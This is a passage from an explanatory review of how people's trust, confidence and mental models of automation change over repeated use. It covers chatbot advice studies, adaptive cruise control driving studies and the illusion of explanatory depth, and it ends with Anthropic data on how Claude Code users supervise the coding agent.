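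They do not rule out that the advice improved, because advice also depends on what the person tells the chatbot. In the control group, people shared about 2.7 personal details per conversation on the first day and 3.4 on the fifth. A chatbot can give more useful advice when it has more details about a problem, even if it keeps no memory from one day to the next. People may also have learned to ask better questions, and the topics assigned to later sessions may have suited the chatbot better. Independent judges could test these possibilities by rating conversations from the first and fifth days without knowing which was which.

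First impressions in this study only partly faded. After the first session, people whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers were 0.39 points less willing to follow its advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it intrusive for a new chatbot to have so much information about them. The gap then shrank by about 0.05 points per session, which would have left about half of it on the fifth day. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would take about eight sessions to disappear.

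The researchers also checked whether people accepted bad suggestions. After the last session, participants asked an AI for unusual uses of a household item, and some of its suggestions were impossible. All three groups accepted similar numbers of these. But participants did this task only once, so the result cannot show whether five days of conversation had made them less critical.

### Carrying trust into a new session

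These experiments measured what people did with the advice and how they felt about the adviser. The reported results don't show how well people could predict whether the AI's next advice would be right, so a rise in trust or reliance could reflect better knowledge of the AI or only greater comfort with it.

In the housing study, half of the participants with an accurate first session had an accurate second session, and so did half of those with an inaccurate first session. The adviser's past accuracy therefore did not help predict its accuracy two days later. A participant who knew this would have expected a 50% chance that the next session would be accurate, and would have checked every suggestion.

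Participants had no way of knowing this, and most software does not alternate between always right and always wrong. Outside the experiment, carrying trust over from one session to the next is usually sensible. It becomes risky when an update changes the AI, or when the user hasn't encountered a stable system's limitations for so long that she has forgotten them.

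## Ten drives over two months with adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is well suited to studying such forgetting because a driver may rarely meet the situations it cannot handle. It controls the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, but not the steering. Its sensors cannot deal with every situation, so the driver has to watch the road and sometimes take over. Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025) note in *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors* that ACC is usually described as a convenience system, not a safety system.

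### Stable after the fifth drive

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). Each drove a test car on the same route ten times within two months. Before the first drive, they read the owner's manual, which explained what ACC does and where it fails. The researchers tracked how well drivers learned to use ACC, how much they trusted it, how favourably they viewed it (their acceptance) and what they believed about it.

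Learning, trust and acceptance all followed a power law, changing a lot at first and less later. They levelled off fairly high after the fifth drive, after 185 km (115 miles) and about three and a half hours of driving, and did not decline over the remaining five drives. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that most of the learning took place during the first drive. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) recounts that trust also rose steeply after the first drive.

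A power law never becomes flat, so "after the fifth drive" means that later changes were too small to detect. Suppose the exponent b in the power-law formula is 1. By the fifth drive, a driver has made 80% of the total gain possible after her first drive, and by the tenth she has made 90%. The last five drives add a tenth of that total, but a study with 15 people can reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Drivers rated their trust only once per session, so the ratings cannot show whether it dipped during the week between drives. Any dip must have been small or brief, since trust did not fall from one drive to the next.

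Learning levelled off at different points in other studies. *Long-term behavioural adaptation and learning curve of humans interacting with AVs* (Mbelekani and Yang, 2023) describes a month-long study from 2001 in which people used ACC in their everyday driving. Most said they became comfortable with it after about two weeks or 2,800 km, 15 times the distance in the study by Beggiato and colleagues. In an experiment with more highly automated driving systems, people's behaviour settled after the second round of use. In a follow-up, their understanding did not settle until the fifth use. These studies measured different things, so they do not give a single number of sessions after which learning levels off.

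### True warnings that faded

While trust and acceptance held steady, Beggiato and colleagues found that limitations described in the manual tended to disappear from drivers' mental models if the drivers never encountered them on the road.

The prediction-error model that Li and Steyvers fitted to their dot task does not predict this, because in that model a belief about a situation that never occurs should not change. The drivers may have forgotten what they had read, or they may have reasoned that a problem they had not seen in several hours of driving was probably not real.

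That reasoning is sound for common problems but not for rare ones. Suppose Ruth reads that ACC can fail when a motorcycle cuts in front of her, and she is 90% sure the warning is true. Ten drives without a failure should lower her belief to about 13% if a true warning would mean a failure on one drive in three, but only to 89.5% if it would mean a failure on one drive in 200. If no motorcycle cuts in during those drives, she has no evidence about the warning.

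Beggiato and colleagues favour the explanation that knowledge fades from memory unless experience activates it. They recommend periodically reminding drivers of the system's limitations, and Beggiato's dissertation suggests using the car's display to do so. To separate forgetting from faulty reasoning, researchers could add a group that reads the manual and then does not drive for two months. If this group forgets as much as the drivers do, time alone can explain the loss.

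### Starting with wrong information

All 15 drivers in the road study began with correct information. The dissertation also covers a driving-simulator experiment, published by Beggiato and Krems in 2013, in which some drivers did not. The researchers divided 51 drivers into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same ACC system. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks.

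During each drive, people also worked on a visual side task. The researchers counted how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers who expect trouble will look at the road and do less of the task. This measured people's expectations without relying on a questionnaire.

| Description the group read | Trust and acceptance | Caution, judged from the side task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Cut back on the task when problems could arise |
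| Idealized, with real problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Cut back only after first meeting a problem |
| Incorrect, with extra problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Less cautious about the extra problems by the second drive |

Over the three drives, the beliefs of the two misinformed groups moved towards those of the correctly informed group. People who had read the idealized description learned about the real problems by experiencing them, while those who had read about extra problems stopped expecting them.

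Dropping a false warning is an improvement, but the drivers on the real road dropped true warnings in the same way. A driver cannot tell them apart from experience if the true warning is about a very rare event, because she sees no failure in either case. Experience therefore brings her beliefs closer to how the system behaves on her own drives, which may differ from how it would behave elsewhere.

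In this experiment, drivers' trust in ACC was a poor guide to how well they understood it. The group with the idealized description understood ACC better after using it, yet trusted it less. The correctly informed group met the same problems but trusted it more, apparently because they had expected the problems. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015) studied 26 drivers, some of whom already used ACC, and found that their mental models became more accurate after the system failed but their trust did not change. Their reactions to the failure depended on their mental models and not on their trust.

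### A stable belief in a feature that did not exist

A driver can also add something to her mental model that was never true. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with ACC for five minutes a day on ten days. The ACC always worked for one group, failed on half of the days for another, and failed every day for a third, accelerating suddenly once the car passed 50 mph.

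After each day's drive, the students drew a diagram of how ACC works, using sticky notes that named its features and functions. Two notes named things that ACC does not include, satellite navigation and an anti-crash system. The researchers considered a student's model settled once the student kept drawing the same diagram. In the group with reliable ACC, this tended to happen by day 4, after less than half an hour of driving with the system. Trust in this group settled later, at about day 7.

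The settled diagrams did not match how the system worked. Across all three groups, a third of the diagrams included the anti-crash system, although the manual warned that ACC was not one. Navigation appeared in only 11%. The sticky note may have put the idea of an anti-crash system into some students' heads, but in interviews and diaries they seemed convinced of it. Many explained that the car had slowed when they came up behind another vehicle. ACC was keeping its gap, which looks like crash avoidance unless the car ahead does something sudden.

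When students crashed in the simulator, they wrote in their diaries that the anti-crash system was malfunctioning. A crash should have been strong evidence that no such system existed, but because they could explain it as a malfunction, neither safe drives nor crashes gave them a reason to change their minds.

The students' trust was no more accurate. Those whose ACC failed every day still reported moderate trust on all ten days. Each group was very small, so the day beliefs settled is approximate.

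### Four sessions with routine or rare problems

If drivers forget the limitations they never encounter, encountering more of them should help. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS* (advanced driver assistance systems), using a simulator and 16 people with little or no experience of ACC. The experiment also appeared in a journal as *Frequency and Quality of Exposure to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Pai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Everyone first read a short overview of ACC, then drove once in each of four sessions about a week apart.

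Every drive contained five planned situations. Three were routine edge cases, such as slow traffic, fog or a group of cyclists. For eight participants, the other two were harmless situations, such as a bridge or a parked police car. The other eight participants instead faced two rare edge cases, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes or an oncoming car in their own lane. The researchers had no suitable crash data, so they used their own expertise to decide which edge cases were rare.

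| Measure over the four sessions | Routine edge cases only | Routine and rare edge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Edge cases met in each drive | 3 | 5 |
| Average understanding score | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Average trust rating | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Share of routine edge cases in which drivers switched ACC off | 25.8% | 15.6% |
| Share of rare edge cases in which drivers switched ACC off | – | 20.3% |

Understanding scores rose from the first session to the fourth in both groups, with no detectable difference in rate. But people who met only routine edge cases needed all four sessions to reach the level that the other group reached after one. By then they had met 12 edge cases, while the other group had met five in its first drive. The number of edge cases alone therefore cannot explain the gap, although, as Pradhan and colleagues note, the groups differed in both the number and rarity of edge cases.

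The gap could have existed before the first drive. Participants first took the test after that drive, and random assignment does not reliably balance two groups of eight. The researchers report a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but each person contributed four scores to the averages. If a person's four scores were much alike, the study had closer to 16 independent observations than 64, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 4.4 points.

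The score also mixes accuracy with confidence. Participants rated their agreement with 54 true or false statements about ACC and said how confident they were in each rating. The researchers converted each rating to a scale from −5 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right). They then multiplied correct ratings by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high confidence, and wrong ratings by 1, 2 or 6. This penalizes people who are sure of something false, but it also raises a person's score when she becomes more confident about something she already knew.

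Suppose Ruth is right about nine statements in ten, and all her ratings are 4 points from the middle of the scale. With medium confidence throughout, her score is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8 = 6.4. With high confidence throughout, it is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 24 = 8.4. She gains two points without learning anything about ACC, which is almost as much as the 2.3-point difference between the groups. Pradhan and colleagues report only the combined score, so some of the rise over the four sessions may come from growing confidence.

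Higher scores also did not clearly lead to safer driving. People in the group with rare edge cases left ACC on in about four-fifths of those cases, even though the researchers had chosen situations that the system could not handle properly. They also switched it off less often than the other group in routine edge cases. They may have come to see the routine cases as minor by comparison, but Pradhan and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to tell. When drivers did take over, their speed and steering did not detectably improve across sessions.

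### More sessions or more kinds of situation?

Everyone completed the same number of sessions, so the comparison between the two groups favours variety. The rise over the four sessions is harder to interpret because each drive contained new situations, and people who had completed more sessions had also seen more kinds of edge case. To separate the effect of more sessions from that of more variety, researchers would need some people to repeat the same drive four times and others to take four different ones.

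Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the number of distinct situations in which she has seen how the system behaves, rather than by hours or kilometres. On this view, a driver who has used ACC on the same easy stretch of motorway a hundred times is still inexperienced. Long experience of easy conditions might even make people careless. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation* reports that one group of drivers was highly distracted throughout a four-week trial of cars that also steered themselves. The researchers had not expected this result, and suggest that these drivers had used the system mostly where it performs well.

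Repeated drives still help somewhat, because a driver needs to see a situation several times to learn how reliably ACC handles it. But they expose her to rare situations very slowly. The table shows the chance that she has met a situation at least once, assuming it is equally likely on every drive.

| How often the situation occurs | Chance of meeting it by drive 5 | Chance of meeting it by drive 10 | Drives needed for a 90% chance |
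|---|---|---|---|
| Every second drive | 97% | 99.9% | 4 |
| One drive in 20 | 23% | 40% | 45 |
| One drive in 200 | 2.5% | 5% | 460 |

By the fifth drive, she has almost certainly met all the common situations on her route but almost none of the rare ones. Her learning curve can flatten then because she has run out of new situations, even if there is a great deal about ACC that she does not know. The plateau that Beggiato and colleagues found is good evidence that people get used to ACC on a familiar route within about five drives, but not that they know the system's error boundary. Limitations that drivers had not met faded from memory, which suggests that their knowledge of the boundary was shrinking. Ruth could reach the same kind of plateau with her cooking partner by always playing in the same kitchen.

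Changing the route after the tenth drive would have directly tested whether drivers had learned something general about ACC, in which case they would have predicted its behaviour as well on the new road as on the old one. Worse predictions would have shown that the plateau depended on the route.

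## Six months with a new car: knowledge and confidence

Car owners use adaptive cruise control (ACC) for far longer than ten drives, and on whatever roads they travel. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 37 people who had bought their first car with ACC within the six weeks before the study. The study lasted 24 weeks and was published by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association AAA.

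The owners took the same test six times. It had 20 true-or-false statements and three pictures of traffic situations. For each picture, the owners had to say what ACC would do and why. Eight questions were about function, such as whether ACC holds the set speed on an empty road. The other 15 were about limitations, such as whether it reliably detects a motorcycle at the edge of the lane. After each true-or-false answer, the owners rated their confidence in it as none, slight, moderate or high.

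### Scores levelled off and confidence kept rising

| Week | Own confidence | Score, all questions | Score, limitation questions | Score, function questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 60.0% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 64.5% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 82.5% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| 24 | 84.1% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 87.8% |

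Over six months, the average score rose by 6.3 percentage points, or about one and a half questions, but the rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The published figures are compatible with anything from a 1-point loss to a 14-point gain. Confidence rose by 13.5 points, which was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Owners' test scores rose 5.1 points by week 4, which was most of their total gain. Confidence also rose fastest in the first month, but it kept rising at every later test. In the last 20 weeks, confidence rose another 4.7 points, while test scores rose 1.2 points.

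Even that last small rise in the score is doubtful. If all 23 questions count equally, the function and limitation scores imply an overall score of 72.1% at week 16 and 73.5% at week 24. Each differs from the published total by about 1.5 points. Missing answers might explain the difference. If the implied scores are right, the overall score barely changed after week 4.

Owners answered almost nine in ten function questions correctly at the start, which left little room to improve. The whole gain came from the limitation questions, and it was also uncertain (p = 0.07). In the ten-drive study by Beggiato and colleagues, drivers who had just read the manual tended to forget limitations they did not encounter. The new owners had less to forget. They started at 57.5% on the limitation questions, where someone who guessed on the true-or-false statements and got all three pictures wrong would score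 40%.

The study probably missed the period when drivers learned fastest. Some owners had been driving their cars for weeks before the first test, and Beggiato found that drivers learned most on their first drive. The study also had no comparison group that took the six tests without using ACC, so some of the rise in confidence could come from seeing the same questions again.

### Twelve confident owners with low scores

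Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their scores and confidence at week 24, using k-means clustering, which groups people with similar values. The week 1 figures in the table are calculated from the final values and the changes that the researchers report.

| Group at week 24 | Owners | Score, week 1 | Score, week 24 | Confidence, week 1 | Confidence, week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
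| High score, high confidence | 10 | 75.3% | 90.5% | 74.4% | 93.6% |
| High score, lower confidence | 8 | 62.5% | 87.5% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Low score, high confidence | 12 | 70.6% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 89.8% |
| Low score, lower confidence | 7 | 62.8% | 51.6% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The 12 owners with low scores and high confidence worried the researchers most. Their confidence rose by 18.5 points while their score fell by 3.6. They were the largest of the four groups and made up almost a third of the sample, although AAA's press release *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) called them a "small, overconfident group".

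A fall of 3.6 points is less than one question per person, so it is safer to say that these owners did not improve than that they got worse. The way the researchers formed the groups also exaggerates how much the owners' scores diverged. Scores depend partly on luck, and an owner who was unlucky at week 24 was more likely to be placed in a low-scoring group. Her earlier scores would then look higher by comparison, even if she had forgotten nothing. This is called regression to the mean. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* illustrates it with dice, where a player who rolls a six will probably roll something lower next time. The effect also applies backward in time, so a player who has just rolled a one probably rolled something higher the time before.

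Suppose all 37 owners always had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly. Their scores would still vary, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. If a researcher divided them by their scores at week 24, the top half would average about 82% and the bottom half about 68%. Both halves would have averaged 75% at week 1, so the top half's knowledge would seem to have risen by 7 points and the bottom half's to have fallen by 7.

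In the real data, the 18 owners in the two high-scoring groups gained an average of 19.6 points, and the 19 in the two low-scoring groups lost 6.4. Luck of this kind could explain at most about half of that 26-point difference. The rest suggests that some owners learned more than others, even though the high and low scorers had started less than 2 points apart. Carney and colleagues report a borderline result for the difference in learning between the four groups (p = 0.05), but their test treats the groups as if they had existed from the start. They could have reduced this problem by using half of the questions to form the groups and the other half to measure change.

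Some of the confident owners may also have been right about their own cars. The test describes a typical ACC system, but Carney and colleagues note that systems differ considerably between cars. One test statement, that ACC can be activated at a standstill, is true of only some cars, so an owner could lose a point for answering correctly about her own.

### What 84% confidence means

The confidence figure is an average rating expressed as a percentage, not a probability. The researchers numbered the four ratings from 1 to 4, averaged them and divided by 4, so an owner with no confidence in any answer would get 25%. The 84.1% at week 24 stands for an average rating of 3.36, a little above "moderate", and does not mean that owners expected to get 84% of the answers right. Subtracting the score from the confidence figure gives 2 points at week 1 and 9 points at week 24, but these differences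 do not measure overconfidence.

If the lowest rating counted as 0% and the highest as 100%, the same answers would give 61% confidence at week 1 and 79% at week 24. Owners' confidence would then start 8 points below their score and end 4 points above it. Neither version measures calibration, and the confidence figure also leaves out the three picture questions. Researchers could measure calibration by asking owners for the probability that each answer is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty.

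Comparing owners with one another avoids this problem, because they all used the same scale. At week 24, the 12 confident owners with low scores were almost as confident as the 10 with high scores (89.8% against 93.6%), although they scored 23.5 points lower. High confidence therefore did not show that an owner knew the system well. Carney and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Lenneman and colleagues interviewed drivers over six months and found a similar group, which they called "misinformed", so the pattern does not depend on this one test.

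### Six months of driving compared with training

Two groups from an earlier study in the same driving simulator show how much the owners still had to learn. In *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety and Performance*, Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2020) asked 231 people four questions about ACC. They recruited those with at most one correct answer for a "weak" group and those with at least three for a "strong" group, then used training to widen the gap in knowledge. The weak group saw a short list of instructions for the controls, while the strong group saw detailed descriptions and diagrams of what ACC does and where it fails. Everyone then took a 20-minute practice drive, during which a researcher gave the strong group fuller answers to their questions.

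| | Weak group, after brief instructions | Owners, after 24 weeks | Strong group, after detailed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39 | 37 | 39 |
| Score on limitation questions | 47% | 66% | 92% |

The limitation questions give the fairest comparison, because the earlier test contained 14 extra questions about operating the simulator's ACC. After six months, owners scored 26 points below the strong group on the limitation questions. *Longer-term exposure vs training* (Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, 2022), a journal article on the same owners, concludes that exposure produced weaker mental models than a short but extensive introduction did.

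The strong group already knew more about ACC when they arrived, and 18 of them had driven a car with it, compared with three in the weak group. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the laboratory training from that of what people already knew. To do so, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the two kinds of training.

The strong group also took the test on the day of their training, while the owners relied on what they had picked up over months. Some of the strong group's knowledge might fade, as it did among the drivers in the ten-drive study. A test six months after the training would show how much of the 26-point advantage remained.

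### Did the scores predict safer driving?

At the end of the six months, 27 of the owners drove in the simulator. Most of the others missed the drive because of COVID-19 restrictions. The analysis covers three situations in which ACC did not react to an obstacle: a slow motorcycle, a work zone, and a car that had drifted towards the edge of the lane. The researchers measured how soon the driver braked or steered.

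Owners' test scores did not predict their reaction times in any of the three situations, but with 27 people, the study could easily have missed a real connection. In the earlier study, drivers with higher scores switched ACC off sooner, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.36 in strength. A study this small would detect such a correlation less than half the time.

When the researchers added the weak and strong groups from the earlier study, people with higher scores reacted faster in all three situations. This result depends partly on differences between the groups. The strong group had higher scores and faster reactions than the weak group, so combining them produces a correlation even if scores and reactions are unrelated within each group. The strong group's greater experience with ACC could also have helped them react quickly.

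The owners' reactions mostly fell between those of the other two groups. They reacted faster than the weak group to the car that had drifted, but more slowly than the strong group to the motorcycle. In the work zone, they did not differ clearly from either group. In the earlier study, five people in the weak group and two in the strong group hit the motorcycle, which is too few collisions to draw a conclusion.

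Carney and colleagues did not test the owners in the simulator at the start, so they cannot say whether six months with ACC made anyone's reactions better or worse. They also had too few people to compare the four groups, so it remains unknown whether the confident owners with low scores were less safe than the others.

### Why confidence can grow without accuracy

Uneventful driving may make people more confident whether or not their beliefs are right. Suppose Ruth thinks that ACC will brake for a traffic cone, and her neighbour knows that it may not. If neither meets a cone in six months, both will have the same experience of hundreds of drives on which ACC worked. Both may become surer of what they believe, although only the neighbour is right.

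The results fit this explanation. Confidence rose almost equally among the confident owners with high scores (19.2 points) and those with low scores (18.5 points), although only one group's score rose. Both increases are inflated because the researchers used final confidence to form the groups. Carney and colleagues also asked owners every week about situations where the car had confused them, but say their data give little insight into what changed people's mental models.

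*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues that people can also mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For instance, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how it uses radio waves. After six months, an owner can set the speed and the gap without thinking. If a questionnaire then asks how sure she is that ACC detects motorcycles, she may instead answer the easier question of how comfortable she is with ACC.

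Something similar may have happened in the weak group of the earlier study. After brief instructions and a practice drive, 36 of the 39 said their knowledge of ACC's functions and limitations had improved. They had just learned to operate the system, but they scored only 47% on the limitation questions, compared with the 40% expected from guessing. Gaspar and colleagues did not give them the full test beforehand, so they may have started even lower.

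### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think that they can explain how things work in more detail than they really can. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener, on a scale from 1 to 7.
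2. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding again.
3. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave further ratings.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

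One suggested reason is that people who can name the main parts of a system assume they know how the parts work together. An owner who knows that ACC uses radar may feel that she understands it, without knowing that the radar can lose the car ahead on a bend. Another is that it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Ruth can tell whether she knows the capital of France, but not whether she knows every limitation of her car. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they already know what they could easily look up, which for a car owner would include anything in the manual.

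Researchers disagree about what the drop in ratings means. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) propose that people judge themselves by one type of knowledge before they explain something and by another type afterwards. If so, ratings may drop partly because the standard has changed.

The illusion helps explain why nothing stopped owners' confidence from growing over six months. Owners rarely have to explain ACC to anyone, so most never find out that their explanation would be wrong. The illusion does not by itself explain why confidence would grow, because Rozenblit and Keil compared ratings within one experiment.

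### Testing the illusion with AI

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted the procedure to an AI that predicts whether borrowers will fail to repay a loan. The AI's explanations coloured each fact about a borrower red if it raised the predicted risk and blue if it lowered it. One group of 107 people took part online, and another 40 people did a shorter version during a video call with a researcher. Both groups rated their understanding of the AI from 1 to 7 at several points.

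| When people rated their understanding | Online group | Video-call group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After describing how the AI works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the AI's output for eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how many predictions were right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people in the online group feel they understood the AI better. They then correctly predicted its output on an average of 2.66 of the eight questions, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than many of them thought. By the end, 72% had lowered their rating of their own understanding, and the average rating was lower than before they saw any explanations.

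Only the video-call group showed a clear drop in confidence after describing the AI. Its members spent about 11 minutes on the description, compared with 7 minutes in the online group. Making predictions did not reduce confidence in either group until people saw the results. This may be relevant to the car owners, who explained at every test what ACC would do in three traffic situations. Carney and colleagues do not mention telling the owners whether their explanations were right, and the owners' confidence kept rising.

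Explanations can make an AI seem better at something it cannot do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people an AI's answers to questions about pictures. Half also saw its explanations. For some questions, the researchers secretly gave the AI a black-and-white version of the picture, which made it answer wrongly. They expected the explanations to reveal that it could not see colours. In one example, the AI named the wrong season and explained that the trees were green, a colour it had not seen. People who saw explanations generally rated the AI as more competent, whether its answers were right or wrong, and were no better at spotting the problem.

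Participants in that experiment saw answers from several AI systems in mixed order so that they would not get used to any one system. The experiment therefore shows how explanations affect first judgements. Someone who worked with the same colour-blind AI for weeks might notice the pattern, especially if she could check its answers.

More recent results are mixed. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI and how much they trusted it. The increase in trust was linked to the increase in perceived understanding, so an explanation that only seems helpful might also raise trust. By contrast, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that explanations improved actual understanding when they gave a range of values that would have changed the AI's decision, such as any income between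 two amounts. Explanations that gave a single value had no significant effect. But neither type was clearly better than the other at helping people imitate the AI's decisions.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) argues that people who have used an AI assistant for weeks may skip its explanations because they believe they already know how it thinks. If so, growing confidence could stop them from correcting their mistakes. The argument is plausible, but it rests on general psychology, and the paper does not follow users over time.

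*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a small three-wave survey, did find that belief in an AI's answers grew. The share of respondents who thought all of its answers to simple problems were correct rose from 22% in the first wave to 25% in the second and 48% in the third. Each wave had only about 20 to 30 respondents, and the number varied, so part of the rise may come from different people answering. The respondents may also have been right, since AI systems make few mistakes on simple problems. As with the car owners, only a comparison with the actual error rate can show whether growing confidence is a mistake.

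## Hundreds of sessions with a coding agent

Car owners can drive for months without seeing adaptive cruise control fail. Developers who use a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software for them, see mistakes far more often. The agent's logs record how developers respond. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) plots how people's supervision of one such agent, Claude Code, changes over hundreds of sessions. Anthropic develops both Claude Code and Claude, the model it runs on.

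In one turn, a user types a request and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns with around ten actions each.

A session here is one conversation with the agent, so a busy developer can have several in one sitting. Anthropic published the curves on 18 February 2026, and they cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the publication date had averaged at least about five a day, including weekends.

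### Approving less and interrupting more

When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but users could turn these requests off. With full auto-approval, Claude carries out every action in a session without asking. An interruption is when the user stops Claude mid-turn.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users | Does the curve flatten? |
|---|---|---|---|
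| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) | Anthropic reports no plateau |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | Around 9% | Perhaps, among the most experienced |

Anthropic describes the rise in auto-approval as gradual, but plots it on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling of experience has the same width. Going from 50 to 750 sessions is about four doublings, so the rate rises by roughly five percentage points per doubling. If each doubling adds the same amount, users need 50 more sessions for the first five points and about 400 more for the last five. Learning would then slow greatly without reaching a plateau, as on a power-law curve. Anthropic expects interruptions to level off eventually, but has too little data on users with very many sessions to tell whether this has begun.

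Both curves are group averages, so a rate of 20% could mean that every new user auto-approves one session in five, or that one new user in five auto-approves every session. Anthropic does not publish individual curves.

### Better supervision or less of it?

Anthropic interprets the two curves as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users may have learned when the agent needs watching. But they may also have mostly stopped checking, and interrupt more because they notice problems only after Claude has acted.

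The published figures show how much the switch to auto-approval would have to explain. Suppose that experience changes only how often people choose auto-approval, and not how often they interrupt once they have chosen. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval and 1% of turns without it:

0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5

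0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9

If the real difference is smaller than this, experienced users must also interrupt more often under the same setting. Anthropic does not report the two rates separately.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude classified 32% as users supplying technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If the 32% applies at every level of experience, interruptions to supply context or corrections rise only from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9% as users gain experience.

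The interruption rate is also a poor guide to how often users reject requests for approval. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Even if only three of the ten actions in a turn needed approval, a user who rejected 3% of requests would reject something in about 9% of turns. A user who switches to auto-approval no longer makes these rejections, so her total corrections could fall while her interruptions rise.

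Other evidence supports both interpretations. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who had used coding agents for a median of 12 months. Of these, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and they did not compensate with extra safeguards. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

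*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Claude Code users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, so they were paying some attention. But across all agents, users kept more of the agent's code in those sessions (65%) than when they wrote code alongside it (56%), and the resulting code had about three times as many security flaws per line. Baumann and colleagues note that people may keep more code because it is better or because they check it less. The security flaws fit the second explanation better, although the two kinds of session may also involve different people and projects.

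Approving every action may not be much of a safeguard either. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, which at one point asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and the decline happened within a session rather than over months. Still, if people catch only about one dangerous request in seven, an experienced user who stops approving each action individually loses only a weak safeguard. The experiment did not test whether people catch more by watching the agent work.

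To choose between the interpretations, researchers would need to know what share of real errors users catch at each level of experience. Suppose Ruth interrupts 5 turns in 100 as a new user and 9 in 100 after 700 sessions, and each interruption stops a serious error. If Claude still makes 10 such errors per 100 turns, the share she catches has risen from 50% to 90%. If her tasks have become harder and Claude now makes 30, the share has fallen from 50% to 30%.

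Researchers would also have to measure how long users take to notice an error and how often users stop an agent that is working correctly. They could plant harmless errors in the ordinary work of users who had agreed to it, and test the same people after 10, 100 and 700 sessions.

### Other explanations for the curves

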